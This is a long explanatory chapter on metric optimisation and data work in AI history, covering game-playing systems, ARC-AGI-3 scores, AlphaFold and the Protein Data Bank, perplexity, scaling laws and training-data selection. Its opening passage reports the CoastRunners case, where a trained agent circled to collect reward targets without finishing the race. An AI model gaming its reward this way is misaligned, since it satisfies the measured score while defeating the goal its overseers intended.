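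Rewarding a system for intermediate steps can go wrong when it can collect the rewards without reaching the goal. In 2016 the OpenAI researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a system they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The system steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored more than human players usually did.

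The algorithm had raised the score, as intended. The researchers had assumed that a high score meant good racing, because for human players it usually does. Someone had to watch the boat to notice the problem, which was not visible from the score alone. In Go the reward was the result of the game, so a program could not increase its reward without winning more often.

### Diplomacy and human conventions

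Self-play has a mathematical justification in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. A suitable self-play method approaches a strategy that, in a balanced game, won't lose on average to any opponent, whether or not that opponent plays like a human.

The guarantee fails when players have to cooperate. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, and each needs allies to advance. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) uses language to illustrate the problem. Agents that had to talk to each other, and learned only from each other, would almost certainly not learn English. The language they developed might work well among themselves but be useless with a human partner. Earlier systems trained by self-play from scratch also did poorly with people in games without conversation, including no-press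 Diplomacy, where players can't send messages, and Hanabi, a cooperative card game built around hints.

The remedy was to let the system look for better moves but penalise it for straying from human ones. In the simplest version, it chooses move $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau(a)$ is how often a network trained on human games would play the move, $u(a)$ is the score the system expects from it, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the system sticks to human play. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but B is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda = 1$, the system plays B about 22% of the time, almost as people do. With $\lambda = 0.02$, it plays B about 97% of the time.

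Diplodocus, the program in the 2022 paper, combined a version of this rule with self-play. Two variants entered a 200-game tournament with human players, including experts, and both averaged a higher score than any human who had played more than two games. In the same year, Meta's Cicero extended the approach to full Diplomacy, with a language model trained on messages between human players. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league.

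More computing power might replace the human games in StarCraft, but it is hard to see how it could in Diplomacy. The rules of Diplomacy don't specify what people expect from an ally, so a system has to learn this from human play or from playing with humans, even though the game's score is exact.

### Language models on unfamiliar games

All of these systems trained on the game they would later play. In 2026 the best general-purpose language models began to do well at games that were new to them. The main evidence comes from a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but it has to work out the controls, the rules and the aim.

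To build the benchmark, the foundation set up its own game studio and had ten members of the public try each candidate game. If fewer than two of them finished it, the game went back to its developer, who could watch recordings to see where players got stuck. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidates. This iterated data design was done only for the test.

The metric compares how many actions the model and a typical successful human need. For each level, the score is

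$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the human's number of actions and $a$ is the model's. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores only 1%. Later levels count for more, and a game's total can't exceed 100%. The details matter when scores are very low. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was third with 0.25%. By April the foundation had adopted an easier human baseline, and Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%.

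Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's reasoning from move to move and condense long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's features |
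|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, scores 62.7% on a like-for-like basis. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different arrangements. The second column still gives some information about the models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose features if they are available to all customers and weren't built for the test.

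ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that, with OpenAI's features switched on, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It kept track of each game in its own compact notation, which recorded where objects were and what it planned to do next.

The source of Astra's skill is much less clear. Astra probably didn't memorise the test, because the foundation kept its games private and made them differ from the 25 public ones. The foundation acknowledges a small risk of leaks, since it has to run companies' models through an outside connection. Even without a leak, a developer could have built thousands of similar games and trained a model to win them. Each game's rules would supply an exact reward, much like the verifiable rewards that developers use to train language models on mathematics and code.

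The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks. While solving one of their puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt included neither the numbering nor the benchmark's name. This suggests that its training data contained many such puzzles, whether or not that was intended.

Some evidence suggests that Claude Opus 5 was also trained narrowly. ARC Prize credited its lead in July to stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and hasn't explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor. It worked out the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse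 than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though his test can't identify the training data. The Decoder speculates that people may have labelled useful moves and failed attempts in similar puzzles.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero's result, Astra's therefore doesn't show that a system can learn to play games well without human data. A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty about games and puzzles, and ARC Prize's account of Astra doesn't cover how OpenAI trained it. To measure how much practice on similar games contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without that practice and publish both scores.

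## AlphaFold, the CASP contest and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists know the amino acid sequences of billions of proteins, but working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Researchers have therefore tried for more than 50 years to predict the shape from the sequence. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements for most of the proteins in a blind test.

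There is a strong case for crediting AlphaFold's success to both metric optimisation and human data work. AlphaFold's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Freiesleben and Zezulka describe as the first for benchmark-driven research. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, write that the prizewinning work depended critically on the public archive of measured protein structures. They work for that archive, so they aren't neutral, but outside researchers have since retrained AlphaFold on small parts of it, which gives some idea of how much the data mattered.

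### A contest on unpublished structures

The benchmark is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories give the organisers protein structures they have solved but not yet made public. Entrants receive only the sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the measured structures. Each round uses new proteins, so researchers can't spend a decade tuning their systems to one test set, as they could with ImageNet. In the 2024 round, 56 laboratory groups supplied 101 targets for 110 research groups to predict.

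CASP's main score for single proteins is the global distance test (GDT). A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and counts how many amino acids end up near the right place. "Near" has four definitions, and the usual version of the score averages them:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_1$ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (Å) of their measured position, $P_2$ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If a prediction puts 60% of the amino acids within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, it scores about 84 out of 100. A prediction that gets one loop badly wrong can still score well for the rest of the chain.

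According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, predictions in the CASP contest improved slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and the difficult proteins remained intractable. The big improvements came in 2018, when DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold, and especially in 2020. A trusted score and open competition were not enough by themselves to produce rapid progress.

### Five decades of other people's experiments

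The Protein Data Bank (PDB) began in 1971 with seven protein structures. Laboratories sent in their results voluntarily at first, and by the 1980s it was clear that many might be lost. Berman and Burley (2025), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, recount how the biochemist Fred Richards and his colleagues petitioned for a rule that nobody could publish a structure without depositing it. A committee of structural biologists issued guidelines in 1989, and most journals eventually made deposition compulsory. The archive reached 10,000 structures in 1999 and 100,000 in 2014.

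*RCSB Protein Data Bank* (Burley, Berman and colleagues, 2017) reports that there were 134,436 structures in the Protein Data Bank a few months before the cut-off date for AlphaFold 2's training data. Curators with doctorates check every submission, and software compares it with what chemists know about how atoms fit together. These checks lead to major corrections in about a quarter of new submissions.

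Burley and colleagues put the cost of replacing the archive at more than $13 billion. *Impact*, from the archive's American branch, RCSB PDB, later raised the figure to over $20 billion by assuming $100,000 for each of more than 200,000 structures. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* (2014) separately estimated $1–10 billion for the nearly 90,000 structures then in the archive. These are rough guesses at the cost of repeating the experiments, and the archive has an interest in a high figure. Even $1 billion is an enormous sum for a training set. By contrast, DeepMind trained each AlphaFold 2 model on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores for about eleven days, although that excludes salaries and failed attempts.

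### How AlphaFold 2 works

Besides measured structures, AlphaFold 2 uses the amino acid sequences of related proteins from different species. These proteins usually have similar shapes but slightly different sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together across species are therefore probably close together in space.

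Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a process with four main steps:

1. The program searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. If it finds measured structures of similar proteins, it can use those too.
2. A network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of amino acids, and repeatedly updates each from the other. The updates work on triangles of amino acids, because the distances A–B, B–C and A–C have to be compatible in a real object.
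3. A second network turns the tables into a position and orientation for every amino acid, and then into positions for the atoms.
4. The program feeds its answer back through the whole network several times to refine it.

The training algorithm did not optimise GDT. Its main loss was, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(d_{ki},\,c)$$

where $d_{ki}$ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom $i$ after lining up the two structures at reference point $k$, typically one amino acid. The cap $c$, which applied in most of training, stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating. Lining the structures up at many points forces the network to place atoms correctly relative to their neighbours, and it also penalises mirror images, which a comparison of distances alone would miss.

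In the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best system's was 2.8 Å. AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.46 Å on thousands of structures that laboratories released after its training cut-off. It did about as well on these as in CASP14, allowing for the fact that whole chains are harder to predict than the separate sections CASP scores.

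Most of AlphaFold's improvement from 2018 to 2020 probably came from the method, as it did at ImageNet between 2012 and 2014. New structures in the training set can't explain the jump. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 only on structures released by 30 April 2018, so almost all of its training set was already public in the year the first AlphaFold competed. Other things did change, including the sequence databases and the similar structures that the program could look up when making a prediction.

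### What the ablations credit

Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and found that many of them contributed to its accuracy, with no single part responsible. They also varied the sequence databases while keeping the trained models fixed. Removing BFD, a collection of 2.2 billion protein sequences, lowered the average score on the CASP14 proteins by only 0.4 GDT points. Removing MGnify, which overlaps with BFD, lowered it by 0.7 points, and removing both lowered it by 6.1 points.

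Accuracy barely changed for most proteins, but it fell by more than 20 points for a few because the program could no longer find enough related sequences for them. Accuracy falls sharply when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences and hardly improves beyond 100. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs these sequences to find roughly the right shape, but can refine the details without them.

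Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions, also helped considerably. The team trained one version of AlphaFold on measured structures, used it to predict shapes for about 356,000 sequences whose structures it had not been given, and kept its most confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. They gave the new network cropped proteins and fewer related sequences so that it would not just reproduce the first model's predictions. This produced hundreds of thousands of extra training examples without new experiments, although the first model could make them only because it had learned from the PDB. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold reaches high accuracy even without this step.

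### Retraining on a small part of the archive

DeepMind released the trained AlphaFold 2 model but not the code for training it. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, wrote their own version and trained it from scratch on about 132,000 unique structures and a set of predicted ones. They scored it with lDDT, a metric from 0 to 1 that measures how accurate the predicted distances between nearby atoms are. On nearly 200 recent proteins, OpenFold averaged 0.911 and AlphaFold 2 0.913.

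They then reduced the training data. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of its training time, so they could do many short runs. Some used random samples of the archive. Others left out whole kinds of protein, using a standard classification that groups proteins into 1,385 "topologies" by how their chains are arranged and connected. One run used mostly proteins made of helices and another used mostly proteins made of sheets, the two most common local patterns in a protein chain. None of these runs used self-distillation, because predictions from a fully trained model would have reintroduced information from the missing data.

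| Training set | Mean lDDT |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chains at random | just over 0.81 |
| 1,000 chains at random | 0.64 |
| Half of the available topologies | 0.79 |
| A tenth of the available topologies (about 6,400 chains) | 0.68 |
| A twentieth of the available topologies (about 2,000 chains) | 0.57 |
| Mostly helices (15,400 chains) | 0.69 |
| Mostly sheets (21,100 chains) | 0.71 |

A model trained on the full archive peaked at 0.83 at this early stage, so training on 7.6% of the data worked nearly as well. The 1,000-chain model scored slightly above 0.62, the first AlphaFold's median in the 2018 contest. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 2's design is 100 times as data-efficient as its predecessor's, and that better designs can matter more than larger datasets. The 100-fold figure is doubtful, because the two scores come from different proteins and OpenFold had newer sequence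 databases to search. The broader conclusion about design is better supported, at least for early training.

Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. The model predicted structures less accurately when trained on the 2,000 chains from a twentieth of the topologies than when trained on 1,000 chains from across the archive. Ahdritz and colleagues stress how well the model predicted unfamiliar folds, and suggest that it learns mainly from local patterns that recur in many different proteins. Its performance on those folds was surprisingly good, but a drop from about 0.8 to 0.57 is still large.

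The 10,000-chain result does not show that biologists could have stopped after 10,000 structures. Nobody trained that model to completion, and it might not have reached 0.91 if they had. Models trained this briefly also haven't learned the rarer local patterns, and lDDT doesn't capture everything that makes a structure physically plausible. A random sample of 10,000 reflects the variety of the whole archive, which the field's first 10,000 structures would not have had. DeepMind's researchers also had the full archive while they were choosing a design.

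Every OpenFold run, including those with small training sets, also used related sequences, which contain so much information about shape that earlier researchers had predicted some structures from them without any measured examples. The results therefore show how few measured structures a good design needs when it also has a huge supply of sequences.

### Inherited and purpose-made data

ImageNet was **purpose-made data**, which its builders collected and labelled so that computers could learn to recognise objects in pictures. The PDB is **inherited data**, which scientists produced for their own use and AI developers later found valuable. Structural biologists mostly chose proteins for their biological importance, to learn, for example, how haemoglobin carries oxygen or where a drug binds.

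The data that AI developers inherit can be far better than any they would pay to have made. The PDB's depositors had trained for years, measured each structure by experiment, and were accountable to colleagues who would use the results. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* puts their number at 60,000 or more. An AI company would probably not have hired them all on the chance that a network might one day learn from their work.

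Developers who inherit a dataset can't easily revise it after seeing where their model fails. DeepMind couldn't order another 10,000 structures of the kinds of protein AlphaFold predicted poorly. It could only choose how to use the existing structures, for example by sampling less often from large families of similar proteins so that heavily studied proteins didn't dominate. The Protein Data Bank's curators did revise their data in rounds, but they did so to correct the structures, not in response to AlphaFold's mistakes.

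The archive's gaps also affect what the model learns. Jumper and colleagues explain that AlphaFold predicts the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. Some proteins switch between very different shapes, and a single structure can't describe them. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained on data with alternative shapes removed. The retrained model predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate, but systematically failed on proteins that refold completely.

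The distinction isn't absolute. From 2000 the American government funded a programme to solve a structure for every distinct protein shape, which is closer to designing a dataset than to studying one protein at a time. The BFD sequence collection, which several CASP teams used, was also custom-made, but its makers used software to sort existing sequences into families rather than asking people to label them.

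### Predictions without a comparable archive

Predictions for single proteins now have little room to improve. The best CASP scores rose slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think most predictions already agree with experiments as closely as experimental error allows. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, also consider the problem largely solved, though not in every local detail. Very large proteins remain harder. In 2024 the predictions were good enough for an assessor to suggest corrections to three of the experimental structures they were scored against.

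Predicting how groups of proteins fit together is a less settled problem. Deep learning greatly improved these predictions in 2022, but antibodies attached to their antigens are still difficult, probably because the two molecules' sequences contain no shared evolutionary record. The most successful team in 2024 combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, and its results were still poor for three of the eight targets.

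Deep learning has failed most clearly on RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. The 2024 contest had 42 RNA targets. Unless a similar structure was already known, almost all predictions were poor, and deep learning did no better than traditional methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably a lack of training data. Ahdritz and colleagues counted only 1,664 RNA structures in the PDB.

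That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since OpenFold learned a fair amount from 1,000 protein chains. The parts of an RNA molecule attract each other differently from those of a protein, and the known RNA structures may be less varied or the related sequences less informative. Testing these possibilities would take an experiment like OpenFold's with many more RNA structures, which laboratories would first have to measure.

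More data will probably arrive sooner for drug design, where the task is to predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein. Deep learning already beats traditional methods at this task, but its predictions are often less accurate than experiments. Two pharmaceutical companies supplied unpublished results from their own drug research for the 2024 contest, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues expect the training data to grow.

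## Language models, perplexity and the choice of training text

Biologists have too few measured RNA structures to train on, but developers of language models have more text than anyone could read. People wrote most of it for other purposes, and it needs no labels. Since the 1970s, researchers have used much the same measure, called perplexity, to score how well models predict the next word. The choice of training text has turned out to matter a great deal, but perplexity is far less useful for making that choice.

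### How perplexity works

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. **Perplexity** summarises the probabilities it gave to the words that did come next:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the test text, and $p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$ is the probability the model assigned to word $w_i$ given the words before it. The expression in the large brackets is the average loss per word, which uses the same negative logarithm as the earlier spaniel example.

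Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of the sentence "The dog barked loudly", then gives "dog" 0.02, "barked" 0.2 and "loudly" 0.5. The product of the four is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10, so the perplexity is 10, the same as if the model had chosen between ten equally likely words each time. If it had given "dog" 0.04 instead of 0.02, the perplexity would have been 8.4.

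Modern models predict tokens, which are often pieces of words, so perplexity per token depends on how the software splits the text. To avoid this, researchers sometimes measure bits per byte, which is the total loss, calculated with base-2 logarithms, divided by the length of the text in bytes. The example sentence has a total loss of 13.3 bits and contains 21 characters of one byte each, which gives 0.63 bits per byte however the software splits it.

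### From speech recognition to scaling laws

Fred Jelinek's speech group at IBM introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure the difficulty of a speech recognition task. Vocabulary size is a poor measure of difficulty, because a task with a 1,000-word vocabulary is easy if only three of those words could come next. Researchers later used perplexity to compare language models, which help a speech recogniser choose between phrases that sound alike.

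For decades, most of these models worked by counting how often short runs of words appeared in text. Neural networks then took over. The first were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which reads a text in order and carries a summary forward. The Transformer, which can look back at all the earlier words directly, followed in 2017. The texts used to test the models changed much less. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses results from 2012 to 2023 for over 200 models on just three datasets, the Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles.

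Perplexity suited this kind of steady improvement because text supplies so much feedback. The ImageNet contest's training set had about 1.3 million labels, which people had to check. In a modest web collection of 9 billion tokens, every token serves as a right answer without anyone labelling it. Perplexity also reflects small gains that would not show up in an error rate. Because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, researchers who lowered it were improving almost the same number as the training algorithm.

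The loss also turned out to be predictable. A **scaling law** is a formula that relates it to the size of the model and the amount of text. The best-known version, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the loss per token, $N$ is now the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Researchers estimate the constants from many smaller training runs. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, for example, doubling the parameters would shrink the second term by about 19%. Developers can therefore forecast the loss of an expensive run before paying for it.

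They can also work out how to divide a budget, since training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised spending most of any increase in computing power on larger models. Hoffmann's team found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work traced the earlier advice to experiments on models that were too small and to a few technical choices. Ho and colleagues calculate that the correction cut the computing power needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four in the largest models. The correction also meant that developers needed much more text.

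### Agents that lower the loss on their own

An AI agent can now improve a language model's loss on fixed text overnight. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a system called autoresearch. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes, checks the bits per byte on text kept out of training, and tries something else. That allows about 12 experiments an hour. techntrek (2026) explains that the agent may edit only the training program and can't change the file that prepares the data, install new software or alter the evaluation.

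Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, during which it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that in a separate 10.5-hour session the agent improved bits per byte by 2.82%. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. The agent also found that one group of parameters lacked a standard safeguard against overfitting, in code that skilled researchers had been tuning for months.

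These gains are real, but they are small and come from small models. The 11% speed-up shows that the 20 changes help beyond the model on which the agent found them. But the five-minute limit favours changes that help quickly. For instance, halving the batch size allows more adjustments to the model in a short run, but may not help in a long one.

Autoresearch is the purest case of metric optimisation in this history, because no person judges any individual result. It is possible only because somebody had already chosen the text and Karpathy had locked it.

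### How people choose the text

The best-known language models of 2022 had learned from carefully selected text, although nobody had checked the documents one by one, the way ImageNet's workers had checked photographs. That year roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, wrote that researchers had once been obsessed with cleaning their datasets but now fed their models "mostly unedited scrapes of the internet" (quoted in Willison, 2022). The remark was right about the lack of individual checks but left out the selection.

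To build the training set for GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI used votes on the discussion site Reddit as a proxy for quality. It collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts OpenWebText, a public imitation of this collection, at about 9 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards.

GPT-3 needed far more text, so in 2020 OpenAI turned to Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish text its researchers trusted (the Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books) from ordinary web pages. The researchers mostly kept pages that the classifier scored as similar to the trusted text, so Reddit users' votes influenced the selection of pages those users had never seen.

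Google filtered its C4 dataset, from the same period, with written rules instead. It kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropped pages that contained placeholder text or words from a list of obscenities. It also dropped any page with a curly bracket, since that usually meant code. This rule cleaned up the prose but removed most examples of programming, which later became one of the main uses of language models.

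The company Hugging Face used a language model to rate pages for FineWeb-Edu, a dataset it released in 2024. It wrote instructions for scoring a page's educational value from 0 to 5 and had Meta's Llama 3 score several hundred thousand pages. It then trained a small classifier to imitate those scores, ran it over a much larger collection, and kept pages that scored 3 or more, leaving about 1.3 trillion tokens.

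This is human data work, but a few people make a small number of decisions that software applies to billions of pages. The language researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed agreed that their field used to undervalue data work, though by 2023 they had noticed growing respect for it.

### Why perplexity can't rank training texts

Suppose one team trains a model on recipes and another on court judgments, and each measures perplexity on held-out text from its own dataset. If the recipe model has lower perplexity, that may only mean that recipes are easier to predict. At the extreme, a dataset that repeats a single sentence would give a perplexity close to 1 and a useless model. The constants in the scaling law also depend on the text, and one of them, $E$, is the part of the loss that no model can remove.

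Testing both models on the same third text, such as Wikipedia, still favours whichever training set is more like that text. Gundlach and colleagues call perplexity a "dataset-relative benchmark" for this reason and left experiments on datasets out of their study.

Curators therefore train a model on each candidate dataset and compare the models on other tasks, such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from school mathematics to law. This is slower and noisier than comparing their losses. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and small models often do barely better, so curators can't use the test to tell which of two small training sets is better.

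### DataComp-LM

The most thorough public experiment of this kind is *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a contest in which entrants improve the data instead of the model. It adapts the idea from an earlier contest for image datasets. The organisers supply 240 trillion tokens of raw Common Crawl text and fix the network design and training program. Entrants choose which text to keep or, in a separate track, mix in text from elsewhere. They then train a model on the result and test it on 53 tasks.

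Entries come in five sizes, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so that small laboratories can take part. The smaller sizes are useful only if the best datasets for small models also work well for large ones. Li and colleagues tested this by training models of several sizes on ten datasets. The correlation with results at 6.9 billion parameters was 0.84 for the smallest models and 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion parameters.

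DataComp-LM reports 416 baseline experiments aimed at finding a good starting dataset. Its main score, CORE, averages 22 tasks that give fairly stable results even for small models, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Even the choice of program for extracting text from web pages mattered. One that removed more of the menus and links raised the score by more than three points over the text that Common Crawl supplies.

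They then compared ways of choosing the best pages from text that had already been through rule-based cleaning. These are the results for a model of 1.4 billion parameters:

| Filter | What it keeps | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| None | All the cleaned pages | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Pages that other sites are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Semantic deduplication | Pages whose content differs from the rest | 27.1 |
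| AskLLM | Pages that a language model considers helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Pages that are easy to predict for a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers | 29.0 |
| fastText | Pages that a simple classifier finds similar to chosen examples | 30.2 |

Perplexity did quite well here, but in a different role, as a measure of how much a page resembled text that people had already chosen. Results on the other tasks showed whether that resemblance was useful.

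The winner, fastText, is much cruder than a language model because it uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words on a page. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The choice of good examples made a large difference. When they came from the kind of sources OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 37.5. When they came from Wikipedia alone, it scored 35.7, below the 36.9 it reached on RefinedWeb, an existing dataset built with rules and no classifier.

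The best examples, which brought the score to 41.0, came from two sources. One was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models. The other was the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people answer questions in simple terms. Li and colleagues used only its high-scoring posts, so Reddit votes helped select the training text, as they had for GPT-2 five years earlier.

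The filter kept the top 10% of pages. Keeping 15% lowered the score to 39.8, and keeping 20% lowered it to 38.7. Adding Wikipedia, books and other sources assumed to be good improved the weaker datasets but made this dataset slightly worse.

Li and colleagues tested the result most cleanly by training two models of the same size on 280 billion tokens each. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3% on MMLU, and the one trained on their dataset scored 50.8%. Meta's Llama 2, a model of similar size, scored 45.8% using seven times the computing power. After a longer run on 2.6 trillion tokens, with some code and mathematics added, their model scored 64%, close to the 66% of Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much computing power. The comparisons with Meta's models are less direct, because Meta also had other aims that the contest hardly tested. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models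 were weaker at code and mathematics.

Li and colleagues also tested whether people could do the filter's job. Sixteen AI professors and graduate students read 499 pages and marked which would be useful for training a language model, with three people judging each page. They agreed 71% of the time. AskLLM matched their judgements better than fastText did, yet it produced a worse model. The best and worst versions of fastText matched the judgements about equally well. Li and colleagues suspect that people would choose pages with too little variety.

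The sample is small, and the readers had no chance to learn because they never saw how their choices affected a model. Still, the result is very different from that of ImageNet, where a person only had to say whether a photograph showed a whippet. Nobody seems able to tell by looking which web pages will improve a language model. People contributed more by choosing the examples and the tests.

### The phi models and the contamination dispute

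Another way to get suitable training text is to generate it with a language model. In 2023 a Microsoft team led by Suriya Gunasekar trained phi-1, a small model for writing Python programs. The training data combined code that a classifier rated as educational with textbooks and exercises written by a larger language model. Phi-1 beat several much larger models on a standard set of short programming problems. Later phi models extended the approach to general knowledge and reasoning.

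Critics suspected **contamination**, meaning that a model had seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. Phi-1's exercises were short programming problems, much like the test. In response, the team removed the exercises most similar to test questions and retrained the model, which still beat a much larger rival. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote new problems in the style of a popular school mathematics benchmark. The phi models were among those that consistently did worse on the new problems than on the originals. They still solved many of the new ones, so memorising can't explain all of their success.

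To check for leaked test questions, Li and colleagues removed passages from their dataset that overlapped with MMLU or with HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Scores rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag, so leaked questions were probably not responsible for their results.

Even with copies removed, their filter may still help the model on the tests in a subtler way, because it favours text that reads like an answer to a question, and most of their tests consist of questions. This is close to what Hardt meant by a student who crams. The gains may reflect more knowledge or just more practice at the format. One result suggests that they weren't limited to exam-style questions. After further training to follow instructions, the model did better than Google's Gemma on a benchmark of open-ended requests, though worse than Llama 3.

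### Dividing the credit between computing power, algorithms and data

Economists often measure technological progress as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress similarly, as the improvement that extra computing power doesn't explain. The estimate therefore includes anything they didn't measure separately, such as better training text.

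Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to 231 of the models they had collected, allowing parameters and data to become more effective each year. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, this amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while the computing power developers used grew about a million-fold. They attribute 60–95% of the improvement to scale and 5–40% to algorithms.

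The split between scale and algorithms has no separate share for data. More text counts as scale, because computing power is roughly $6ND$, where $D$ is the amount of text. Improvements in text quality count as algorithmic progress, because they let a model reach the same perplexity with less computation. Ho and colleagues say their method can't separate the quality of the data from how efficiently the algorithm uses it.

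Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by training small Transformers with and without particular algorithmic improvements and measuring how much computation each one saved. Most saved less than half of the computation. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale, well short of the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

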